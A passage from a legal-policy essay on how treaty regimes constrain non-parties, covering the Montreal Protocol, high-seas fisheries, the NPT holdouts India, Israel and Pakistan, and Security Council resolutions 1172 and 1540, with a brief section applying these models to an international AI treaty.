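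From 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties. In 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to non-parties and began to ban imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. These limits kept non-parties from profiting by ignoring the Protocol's controls. A non-party could avoid the trade limits without joining if the parties found that it was complying with the controls and it supplied the data to prove this.

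Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and it now has 198 parties. They have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. A scientific assessment released in January 2023 projected that, under current policies, the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 over most of the world.

The trade limits were only one reason countries joined. China and India stayed out at first, partly because they did not want to pay to replace chemicals that rich countries had used for decades. In 1990 the parties created a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. Still, countries that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and export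 markets, which gave them a much stronger reason to accept the fund's offer.

Fishing has been harder to control. Regional organisations set catch limits for the high seas, but shipowners can try to avoid them by registering vessels in countries outside the organisation. Under the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, parties may fish a regulated stock only if they join the organisation or apply its rules. They must also take lawful steps to deter non-parties' vessels from undermining those rules. A 2009 agreement on port controls requires parties to refuse entry to a vessel if they have good evidence that it has fished illegally or outside the rules, except to inspect it or in an emergency. They can do this even if the country where the vessel is registered has accepted neither agreement, because every state may decide who uses its ports.

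The best results come from the Southern Ocean, where poachers caught Patagonian toothfish (often sold as Chilean sea bass). The estimated illegal and unregulated catch fell from more than 30,000 tonnes in the 1996–97 season to less than 3,000 tonnes in 2003–04. Since 2000, members of the commission that manages Antarctic fisheries have required papers tracing each catch from ship to market. Naval patrols and a decline in the number of fish also contributed to the fall.

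The record is worse elsewhere. *Protecting the high seas from illegal, unregulated, and unreported fishing* cites a 2014 estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that 64 per cent of migratory stocks on the high seas were overfished or being overfished. That figure reflects more than port controls, because vessels can also overfish legally when catch limits are too generous. But it shows that closing ports to outsiders cannot save a stock if the members' own rules are weak.

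Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes applying the fisheries measures to seabed mining. States would treat mining outside the International Seabed Authority's system as "illegal, unreported and unregulated", and use port controls, market restrictions and limits on subsidies against it. Wang considers the fisheries regime a success, which is too generous given the state of high-seas fish stocks, but the proposal has a good legal starting point. Under Article 137 of the Law of the Sea Convention, parties may not recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes from the Area outside the Convention's system. They could close their ports to such minerals without first having to prove that the common heritage principle binds the United States.

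The practical difficulty is the size of the United States market, which is much larger than those of the small countries where poachers register their ships. The Metals Company has relied on a Japanese smelter and a Swiss-based offshore contractor, so Japan and Switzerland could seriously delay it. Over time, though, American companies could land, refine and sell the metals at home.

### Both models applied to AI

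An objective regime would not help the 150 parties in the test case. Antarctica has no generally recognised sovereign, and the parties to the other territorial regimes usually included the state in charge of the territory. A holdout trains AI models on its own territory, so it has the power to decide what happens there. Waldock's proposed article would have required the holdout's consent, and most of the Commission thought even this was too generous to the treaty's parties. Moving the data centre to a ship or satellite would make little difference, because either would normally remain under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it.

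The parties could create an international AI agency whose legal existence even a holdout would have to accept, since they could plausibly claim to be the kind of majority the ICJ described in 1949. The agency could bring a claim if the holdout's officials injured one of the agency's inspectors, but it could not demand entry to the holdout's data centres.

Article 36 allows a gentler method, in which the parties could give non-parties a right to use shared safety research or computing facilities on condition that they accept inspections. A small state might find this attractive, but it would have to meet the conditions only while it used the right.

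The Montreal Protocol is a better model. Parties could refuse to buy AI services from non-parties or to sell them the chips needed for training. They could also copy the Protocol's exemption and treat a non-party like a party if it stayed below the danger threshold and let inspectors confirm this. This would make it harder for a holdout to argue that the parties were punishing it merely for not joining.

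Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell from an AI system's answers how much computing power its developer used to train it. The Montreal parties had a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 they decided that banning imports of these goods was not feasible. Limits on chips and data-centre equipment would be easier to enforce than limits on AI services, which a company can sell over the internet or through a subsidiary in a member country.

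A small state with one large data centre would have strong reasons to comply, since it would depend on imported chips and foreign customers. A leading AI power would have less reason to, since it would have a large market of its own and might make some of the hardware that the parties needed. The Montreal Protocol began with the United States and most of the other large consumers of CFCs as parties, so its trade limits never had to work against a country that powerful.

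## India, Israel and Pakistan outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nearly every UN member has joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have built nuclear weapons. South Sudan has not joined either, but its absence hardly matters because it has no nuclear programme.

### The bargain and the 1967 cut-off

The NPT, in force since 1970, sets different rules for nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not make or acquire them. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return,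 the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Israel has never acknowledged a test.

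All three could therefore join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. Green concludes in *India's Status as a Nuclear Weapons Power under Customary International Law* that India would then have to disarm. Article II bans making or acquiring nuclear weapons and does not mention keeping them, but the safeguards would leave a new party no lawful way to keep an arsenal. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them before it joined in 1991.

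Moving the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board. Many of those states gave up their nuclear options when they joined and would be unlikely to reward countries that did not.

The date also affects how parties must treat outsiders. Articles I and III restrict help and exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined. A French company, for example, may not sell India reactor fuel unless the fuel is under safeguards. These rules limit what India can buy, but they impose the duty on France.

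### What each state rejected and what it accepted

India took part in the negotiations. It wanted a treaty under which the nuclear powers would give up their arsenals and other countries would promise not to acquire any, according to the *Counter-Memorial of India* (2015), India's written defence filed with the ICJ. The final text let the five powers keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament in April 1968 that "considerations of national security" would guide India's decision. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964.

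Indian politicians later called the system "nuclear apartheid". The treaty does discriminate, because the only legal difference between China and India is the date on which each exploded a nuclear device. India has not softened its position. In 2009 its UN ambassador wrote that India would not join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and did not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified.

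Pakistan's reasons for staying outside the NPT have mostly concerned India. For years it offered to join if India did. It dropped the offer after both countries tested weapons in 1998, and has since also complained of discrimination.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s its governments have said that Israel will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East, without explaining what "introduce" means. They argue that the NPT did not stop parties such as Iraq and Libya from secretly pursuing weapons, and that regional disarmament has to follow a lasting peace. When the 2010 NPT review conference called on Israel to join, the government replied that the conference had no authority over a state that had not signed.

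All three have accepted some related restrictions:

| State | Safeguards | Export controls | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | On the facilities it lists as civilian, under a 2009 agreement with the IAEA | A 2005 law; membership of three of the four main export-control groups | Voluntary moratorium since 1998 |
| Pakistan | On its civilian power reactors and some research reactors | A 2004 law | Voluntary moratorium since 1998 |
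| Israel | On a small research reactor at Soreq, but not on the Dimona reactor, the presumed source of its plutonium | Follows the main supplier groups' guidelines without being a member | Signed the 1996 test-ban treaty but has not ratified it |

The safeguards agreements are binding, but only for the facilities they list. The moratoria on nuclear testing are less clearly binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public promises to stop testing in the atmosphere were legally binding, but India and Pakistan have been careful to describe their own restraint as voluntary.

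### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it did consent to the ban. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. The other parties have never agreed on whether this was valid. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191, including North Korea.

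In July 2006, a few months before North Korea's first nuclear test, the UN Security Council deplored the country's pursuit of nuclear weapons "in spite of" its NPT obligations. Green suggests that the Council may have thought the ban still bound North Korea as customary law, but acknowledges that it may instead not have regarded North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty as valid. The second reading is more natural, because the Council referred to obligations under the treaty and did not mention custom. That reading does not support the idea that the NPT binds states that never joined.

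### Is the ban on acquiring weapons custom?

If the ban in Article II has become customary law, it binds India, Israel and Pakistan unless they are persistent objectors. The best argument that it has become customary law is that states have widely obeyed it, with a record of compliance that few customary rules match. Green cites a count of 23 states that in the 1960s had nuclear weapons, were researching them or were openly seeking them. Only nine have them today. South Africa and Ukraine gave up weapons on their territory, and Brazil and Libya ended their programmes.

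But almost all the states that comply with the ban are parties to the NPT, so their compliance does not show that they think custom requires it. Green found that governments rarely described the ban as custom, though Venezuela did so at the Conference on Disarmament in 1998. The conduct of non-parties would be better evidence, but every state with an advanced nuclear programme that has stayed outside the treaty has built weapons.

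The 1967 date also makes it harder to treat the NPT's rules as custom, because a treaty rule can become custom only if it could serve as a general rule of law. Daniel Joyner, a specialist in arms control law whom Green cites, argues that the NPT's rules could not, because the treaty is an exchange of different promises between two groups of states. Green replies that custom can place different duties on different states, as regional custom does. He is right in principle, but states in a region usually develop their custom through their own dealings with one another. States outside the NPT are much less likely to have accepted as law a rule that forbids them the nuclear weapons it allows five other states. An AI treaty would face the same objection if it let countries keep dangerous models trained before a certain date.

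Green concludes that the ban has probably not become customary law, and the weakness of the evidence from non-parties supports him. If he is wrong, India has a strong claim to be a persistent objector. One writer he cites dates the customary ban to the mid-1990s, when India had been objecting for about thirty years. In 1997 India, Israel and Pakistan cast the only votes against a paragraph in a General Assembly resolution urging non-parties to join the NPT, while 162 states voted for it. Green also counts India's nuclear tests as objections. Conduct alone may not be enough, but India has also stated its objections explicitly many times.

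Israel and Pakistan have weaker claims than India. Both voted for the June 1968 General Assembly resolution that commended the NPT, while India abstained. Pakistan long offered to join the treaty if India did, which suggests that it objected more to India's freedom to build weapons than to the ban. Israel has clearly rejected the treaty's authority, but it can hardly insist on a right to possess nuclear weapons while refusing to say whether it has any.

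### Is the duty to negotiate disarmament custom?

Green thinks Article VI cannot be treated as custom because the nuclear-weapon states have ignored it. He adds that the duty would not apply to India anyway, since India does not count as a nuclear-weapon state. The second point is mistaken, because Article VI applies to "each of the Parties", including those without nuclear weapons. A customary version could therefore apply to every state.

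In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ declared unanimously that states have an obligation to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. It did not expressly limit this obligation to parties to the NPT, and it said that nuclear disarmament needed the cooperation of all states. However, in its reasoning, the court described the obligation as "formally" concerning the 182 states that were then parties.

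Marco Roscini relied on that passage in *My thoughts on the customary status of Article VI of the NPT* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law. He argued that Article VI could not become custom while the states with nuclear weapons opposed it in their statements and conduct, because they were the states it specially affected. *A Reply to Roscini* (2014), on the same blog, argued that Article VI also specially affected the many other states that could have built weapons but gave up the option partly in exchange for it. The reply added that if the five nuclear-weapon states had failed to negotiate, they had broken the treaty, and their breach should not help to prevent a customary rule. It conceded that nobody had yet studied state practice on the question thoroughly.

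The argument about breach is persuasive up to a point. The five governments say they are complying with Article VI, and they do not deny that the duty exists. But they accepted that duty by treaty, so their statements do not show that it also binds India.

India's votes are better evidence. It has regularly supported an annual General Assembly resolution that endorses the ICJ's 1996 conclusion and calls on all states to fulfil the obligation to negotiate. India told the ICJ that it was the only nuclear-armed state to support the resolution consistently. These votes would make it difficult for India to claim that it had persistently objected to a duty to negotiate. Its Counter-Memorial described India as a persistent objector to the NPT, but a non-party needs no exemption from a treaty, and a state can object to the treaty as a whole without rejecting this duty under customary law.

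The case that customary law obliges India to negotiate is therefore stronger than the case that it bans India's weapons, though neither is proved. A duty to negotiate would also require much less of India, which could keep its arsenal while it negotiated in good faith with the other nuclear powers. India says it would welcome such talks.

### The Marshall Islands cases

On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands sought a ruling on this duty by filing applications at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. The United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands for the UN. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the court's general jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six states to accept its jurisdiction for these cases, and none did.

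The United Kingdom was a party to the NPT, so the Marshall Islands could accuse it of violating Article VI as well as customary law. The Marshall Islands had to rely on customary law alone against India and Pakistan. It asked the court to declare that India had broken customary duties to negotiate disarmament and end the arms race, and to order India to take all necessary steps to comply within a year.

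Among its objections to the case, India said the two countries had no legal dispute, since both supported disarmament. It also cited the *East Timor* judgment to argue that the court could not decide whether India had failed to negotiate when most of the states it would have to negotiate with were absent. Pakistan filed written objections but did not attend the hearings, Pakistan Today reported. *The Clarion Call from the Atolls*, an analysis by the Indian defence institute IDSA, reports that Pakistan denied that Article VI created a duty owed to all states and said that proceeding against only some of the nuclear powers would be discriminatory.

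On 5 October 2016 the ICJ dismissed all three cases because it found that no dispute existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges upheld this objection by nine votes to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the case against the United Kingdom they split eight to eight, and the President cast the deciding vote, according to the ICJ's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016).

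The ICJ's *Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) in the Indian case held that a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the applicant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had told a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". India was present, but the court thought the statement too general because it did not specify what India had done wrong. The court also held that filing a case could not create the dispute needed to bring it.

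Judge Cançado Trindade of Brazil objected in his dissent to requiring a state to warn its opponent before suing. He traced this requirement to the court's 2011 judgment in a case between Georgia and Russia, and considered it inconsistent with the court's settled case law. He thought the long-standing conduct of India and the Marshall Islands was enough to show that they disagreed. His criticism has force, since the arguments in court left no doubt about the disagreement. But under the majority's test, a respondent at least learns what it is accused of before a case begins, and a small state can meet the test by sending a specific complaint to each government.

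The court did not decide whether a customary duty to negotiate exists or whether India or Pakistan had breached it. The Marshall Islands did not file again. In 2017 the United Kingdom changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consent. A second case against the United Kingdom would therefore probably fail, even if the Marshall Islands first sent it a detailed complaint.

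### How other states have treated them

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted safeguards. In resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards urgently. It did not invoke its power to impose sanctions, nor did it order Israel to disarm or join the NPT. Israel has never complied with the call for safeguards, and the Council has not punished it for refusing.

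At their 2000 review conference, parties to the NPT urged all three states to join "promptly and without condition" as non-nuclear-weapon states, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear States Do Not Comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2015). Individual governments have often been less insistent. Declassified American records indicate that by 1970 the Nixon administration had stopped pressing Israel to sign, on the understanding that Israel would keep its weapons undeclared and untested.

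India faced trade restrictions for much longer. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state that had not put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The restriction was a serious problem for India, which had little uranium of its own and wanted to expand nuclear power.

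In September 2008, after strong American lobbying, the Group exempted India from this requirement. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards, continue its test moratorium and tighten its export controls. It kept its weapons, and inspectors still had no access to its military reactors.

The waiver counts against the claim that custom forbids India's arsenal, although it did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The Group acts by consensus, and its members included all five recognised nuclear powers and most other major exporters. They made exceptions to their trade rules in return for specific Indian promises, and did not require India to disarm. They may only have been pragmatic, as a defender of the customary ban could argue, but governments that believed India was in continuing breach of a customary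 duty would have had good reason to say so before agreeing to trade with it.

Pakistan sought similar treatment and did not get it. One reason was that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading scientist in its weapons programme, had run a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India applied to join the Suppliers Group in 2016 but has not been admitted, mainly because China opposes membership for a state outside the NPT. India and Pakistan have the same legal status under the NPT, so India's success in 2008 owed more to its export record, its large market and its value to the United States as a partner than to its legal status.

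### Arsenals and the 2026 review conference

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that India had 190 nuclear warheads and Pakistan 170 in January 2026 (National Herald, *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI*, 2026). SIPRI's earlier yearbooks put Israel's arsenal at about 90. India also appears to have started keeping a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, after previously storing them separately. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025.

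The parties to the NPT met in New York in April and May 2026 for their five-yearly review and, for the third conference in a row, failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to American insistence on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, reports that the draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of the 1995, 2000 and 2010 conferences. The failure to adopt it did not change the legal position of India, Israel or Pakistan, because a review conference can renew its call for them to join but cannot impose the treaty on them.

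## The Security Council and pressure on India and Pakistan after 1998

The UN Security Council can give orders to India, Israel and Pakistan, which a review conference of the NPT cannot do. The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

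### Consent given in advance

Members of the United Nations "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of ..." under Article 25 of the UN Charter. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) summarise in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as trade sanctions, or authorise military action. Members' duties under the Charter override their duties under any other treaty (Article 103).

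The Council can therefore bind a state to a rule that the state rejects. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Council acted under Chapter VII and decided that the country "shall abandon" its nuclear weapons. North Korea's duty to disarm then also came from the Charter, so it hardly mattered whether the country had validly left the NPT. North Korea has since carried out five more nuclear tests.

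Formally, the state has still consented, because every Council order rests on a treaty that the state joined. In the same way, a company that agrees to arbitration is bound by an award it dislikes. But a UN member agrees to much more, because it cannot know what the Council will order decades later and the Charter has no clause on leaving. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 and returned the next year. India was a founding member in 1945, two years before independence, so a government under British control gave its original consent. Every Indian government since independence has chosen to remain a member, which is better evidence that India accepts the Charter.

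Under Article 25, members promised to carry out only those Council decisions made "in accordance with the present Charter", so a state can accept the Council's authority and still argue that a particular order exceeds it. India and Pakistan both made similar arguments after they tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### The tests of May 1998

India announced three underground nuclear explosions on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. It had not tested since 1974, and according to *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (Cronin, 1998), the explosions appear to have taken American intelligence completely by surprise. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

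Neither country had broken a treaty. Both were outside the NPT, and neither had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which was not in force. The Council first responded to the Pakistani tests with a statement by its president, reproduced in Kyodo's *Text of U.N. Security Council resolution on N-tests* (1998), which said that the two countries had acted contrary to a "de facto moratorium". That phrase described what other states were doing at the time, and the statement did not accuse India or Pakistan of breaking the law.

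On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172. It condemned the tests, demanded that there be no more, and called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them. It urged them to join the NPT and the test-ban treaty "without delay and without conditions", and recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) records that Egypt, Iran and the United Arab Emirates complained about Israel in the debate. The resolution did not name Israel and covered it only through a general appeal to all states that had not joined the two treaties.

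### Why resolution 1172 did not bind

Lawyers usually read the resolution as a set of recommendations. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, on Namibia, held that a resolution can bind without relying on Chapter VII, but that whether it does depends on its language, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it invokes.

Resolution 1172 does not invoke Chapter VII. Its preamble repeats an earlier statement that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace, but it describes the Indian and Pakistani tests as a threat to "global efforts towards nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament". The Council "demands", "calls upon", "urges" and "encourages", but it "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda. In the discussion, Russia said that the economic sanctions some governments had already imposed were unjustified,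 and noted that the resolution contained none.

The best argument for a binding duty concerns the demand to stop testing, since "demands" is the strongest of these verbs. But governments disagree about whether it is binding. When the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza in March 2024, the United States called the resolution non-binding, while China, Slovenia and others insisted it was binding, as Sijie Wang (2025) notes in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*. Even if "demands" is binding, the calls to disarm and to join the NPT used weaker words.

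### How the two governments answered

India's ambassador objected before the vote in a letter of 4 June, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response* (1998). The ambassador wrote that urging a state to join a treaty without conditions was "tantamount to coercion" and violated the principle that states must freely consent to treaties, and also asked why the Council had taken no notice of more than 2,000 earlier tests by other countries.

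The complaint about coercion is weak, because the Council urged India to join and attached no penalty if it refused. The complaint about double standards is much harder to answer. Costa Rica, one of the resolution's sponsors, admitted that the Council had not protested against earlier nuclear tests.

On 8 June Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee responded to the demands in parliament. He said the demand to stop testing was redundant because India had already begun a voluntary moratorium, which it might be willing to turn into a legal obligation. India would negotiate a treaty to end the production of fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a bomb), but would not stop its own production first. He called the demand to end the nuclear and missile programmes "unacceptable" and said every sovereign country had the right to make such decisions itself.

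Pakistan's ambassador told the Council that India's tests had left his country no choice. He argued that "treaty provisions cannot be enforced on non-parties" and that non-proliferation was outside the Council's competence. He was right about treaties, but his second claim was doubtful even then, because the Council had declared in 1992 that proliferation threatened international peace, and Chapter VII empowers it to act against such threats. Yet he also promised that Pakistan would keep complying with its Charter obligations. Both governments denied that the Council had used its powers properly, but neither claimed to be exempt from Article 25.

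### Sanctions without a binding resolution

The United States could stop giving aid without the Council's permission. The Glenn Amendment, first passed by Congress in 1977, required the president to impose sanctions on any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). The law used the NPT's definition of such a state. India and Pakistan had never accepted that definition, but Congress could use any definition it chose to decide who received American money.

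President Clinton imposed the sanctions on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May. They ended most aid and all military sales, stopped government credits and guarantees, barred American banks from lending to the two governments and restricted exports of sensitive technology. They also required the United States to oppose loans from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001), a report for Congress, explains that no president had used the law before and that it gave Clinton no power to lift the sanctions.

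According to Morrow and Carriere's *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1999), India lost $51.3 million in American aid in 1998, a tiny sum for its economy. The loss of export finance mattered more because it immediately affected about $500 million of pending American exports to India. Fourteen other countries suspended aid, but only Japan's cuts were large. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans to India and $30 million in grants. It also suspended its loans to Pakistan, which had totalled $231 million in 1997–98, and cancelled about $55 million in grants.

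India could absorb this. Net capital inflows in April to June 1998 were about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a drop equal to roughly one per cent of national income. But India had reserves worth six months of imports, and it soon raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad.

Pakistan was far more exposed than India. It had little American aid left to lose, because the United States had cut off aid in 1990 over Pakistan's nuclear programme, but it depended on a $1.56 billion IMF programme, of which $1.2 billion was still to come. With less than 18 per cent of the IMF's votes, the United States could not block the money alone, but the other large shareholders joined it. Pakistan's foreign exchange reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November. By mid-July the rupee had lost 28 per cent of its value on the open market. The government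 cut its growth forecast for the year from 6 per cent to 3.1 per cent.

The sanctions did not cause all of this damage. Morrow and Carriere blame a decade of economic mismanagement for Pakistan's dependence on the IMF. On the day of the first tests, the government also froze all foreign currency accounts to prevent a run on the banks, and Pakistanis abroad stopped sending money home. But Pakistani share prices fell on news that IMF money would be delayed and rose on news that sanctions might end, which suggests that the sanctions did serious harm.

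### From wheat to September 2001

Congress began to ease the sanctions less than two months after the first Indian test. Pakistan was an important buyer of wheat from the American Northwest, and farmers did not want to lose the sale. In July 1998 Congress exempted credits for food exports. In October it let the president waive many of the other economic sanctions for a year. Clinton announced in early November that he would do so, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments on testing. American officials could then support IMF loans to Pakistan again.

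A year later Congress allowed waivers without a time limit. Clinton waived more sanctions for India than for Pakistan, where the army had just seized power. By August 2001 George W. Bush's administration was preparing to lift most of the remaining sanctions, mainly to build closer ties with India. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. On 22 September Bush waived the nuclear sanctions still in force on both countries, though separate restrictions on aid to Pakistan, over the coup and unpaid debts, stayed in place for a time. Japan ended its measures the following month.

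The sanctions had lasted three years and four months, but the most costly of them had been in force for only about six months.

### What happened to each demand

| What the Council asked for | Verb it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No more nuclear tests | Demands | Neither country has tested since May 1998 |
| An end to developing nuclear weapons, and no deployment | Calls upon | Both have built much larger arsenals |
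| An end to developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | Calls upon | Both tested new missiles in April 1999 and have kept developing them |
| An end to producing fissile material for weapons | Calls upon | Both kept producing it |
| Confirmation that they would not export weapons technology | Calls upon | Pakistan passed an export-control law in 2004 and India in 2005 |
| Membership of the NPT and the test-ban treaty | Urges | Neither has joined either treaty |
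| Talks with each other | Urges | Their prime ministers met at Lahore in February 1999, but their armies fought in Kashmir that summer |

Outside pressure is a better explanation of why the Indian and Pakistani moratoria on testing lasted than of why the tests stopped. India announced its moratorium before the Council voted, and had said that its planned series of tests was complete. Pakistan announced its own a few days after the resolution, but it had tested in reply to India and had less reason to continue once India stopped. Under the American law of 1999, the sanctions waivers would lapse for either country if it tested again, which gave each a reason not to.

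The two governments came closest to a larger concession in September 1998, when both indicated that they were ready to sign the test-ban treaty, but neither did. Pakistan's foreign currency reserves were close to running out at the time. The United States soon relaxed the sanctions, and in October 1999 its Senate rejected the treaty, which made it awkward for American diplomats to press other countries to join.

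Longer sanctions might have achieved more. Morrow and Carriere decline to judge the effect on policy because the sanctions ended too quickly to be a good test. They argue that the law was still worth keeping as a warning to other countries, and suggest that fear of sanctions might have delayed the Indian and Pakistani tests for years. That is speculation, though, and the threat did not ultimately prevent the tests.

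Pakistan's experience makes it doubtful that longer sanctions would have led to disarmament. Its government went through a severe financial crisis without offering to give up its weapons. It regarded them as protection against India, which was larger and had just tested its own, and no loan could replace that protection. India had similar fears about China and was under much less financial pressure. Both governments made concessions that did little to weaken them militarily.

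A legally binding resolution might not have changed this. North Korea clearly has a legal duty to abandon its weapons, yet it has kept them through much harsher sanctions. But a binding resolution can oblige all other states to take part in the sanctions, whereas in 1998 each government decided for itself when to resume lending.

### Resolution 1540

Six years later, the UN Security Council placed binding duties on India, Israel and Pakistan. In *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Council introduced these duties with the words "Acting under Chapter VII" and decided what "all States shall" do. It feared that terrorists might acquire weapons of mass destruction, and Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan had recently confessed to his nuclear sales.

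Every state must refuse to support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons. It must also account for and protect related materials, and control its borders and exports. According to the Acronym Institute, the resolution's first three paragraphs, which set out these duties, are binding, while most of the rest is only a political commitment.

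The export controls place the three countries outside the NPT under obligations similar to some that the treaty's members had accepted. But the resolution does not require any government to disarm or join a treaty. Under paragraph 5, it does not alter the rights and obligations of the NPT's parties, so it does not affect the five recognised arsenals either. A resolution ordering India and Pakistan to give up their weapons would have met far more resistance.

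All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1540, including Pakistan, which held an elected seat. India was not on the Council. The day before the vote, its ambassador supported the resolution's aim but set out objections in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004). India could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Nor would it accept "externally prescribed norms or standards, whatever their source" on matters for its parliament if they were contrary to its national interests.

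The first of these points did not conflict with the resolution, because the duties came from the Council and not from the NPT. The second went too far, because a state that has promised to carry out the Council's decisions cannot reserve the right to ignore those it considers contrary to its interests. In practice, the export-control laws that India and Pakistan passed cover much of what the resolution requires. The resolution was not the only cause, since the exposure of Khan's network gave Pakistan another strong reason to act.

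### Was the Council legislating?

India's more serious objection was that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter had not given it. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, points out that before 2001 the Council had always responded to specific conflicts, even when it set up war crimes tribunals, drew a border and administered territories in the 1990s. Resolution 1373, which it adopted two weeks after the attacks of September 2001, required all states to act against terrorism in general, with no end date. Resolution 1540 did the same to keep terrorists and other private actors from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, and it was not a response to any one attack.

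Critics said rules of this kind should come from treaties, which every state can help to write and is free to refuse. Only fifteen states vote in the Council. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* describes how the five permanent members discussed the resolution's text among themselves for months before showing it to the others. India asked who would "monitor the monitors". Pakistan feared the reference to Chapter VII might later serve as an excuse for war.

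Supporters replied that existing treaties had not been written with terrorists in mind and that negotiating a new one could take years. The United Kingdom denied that the resolution authorised force and said any enforcement would need a new decision. The Council also held an open meeting at which more than thirty non-members commented on the draft, and made some changes afterwards. Supporters can also cite Article 39 of the Charter, which covers "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from one place.

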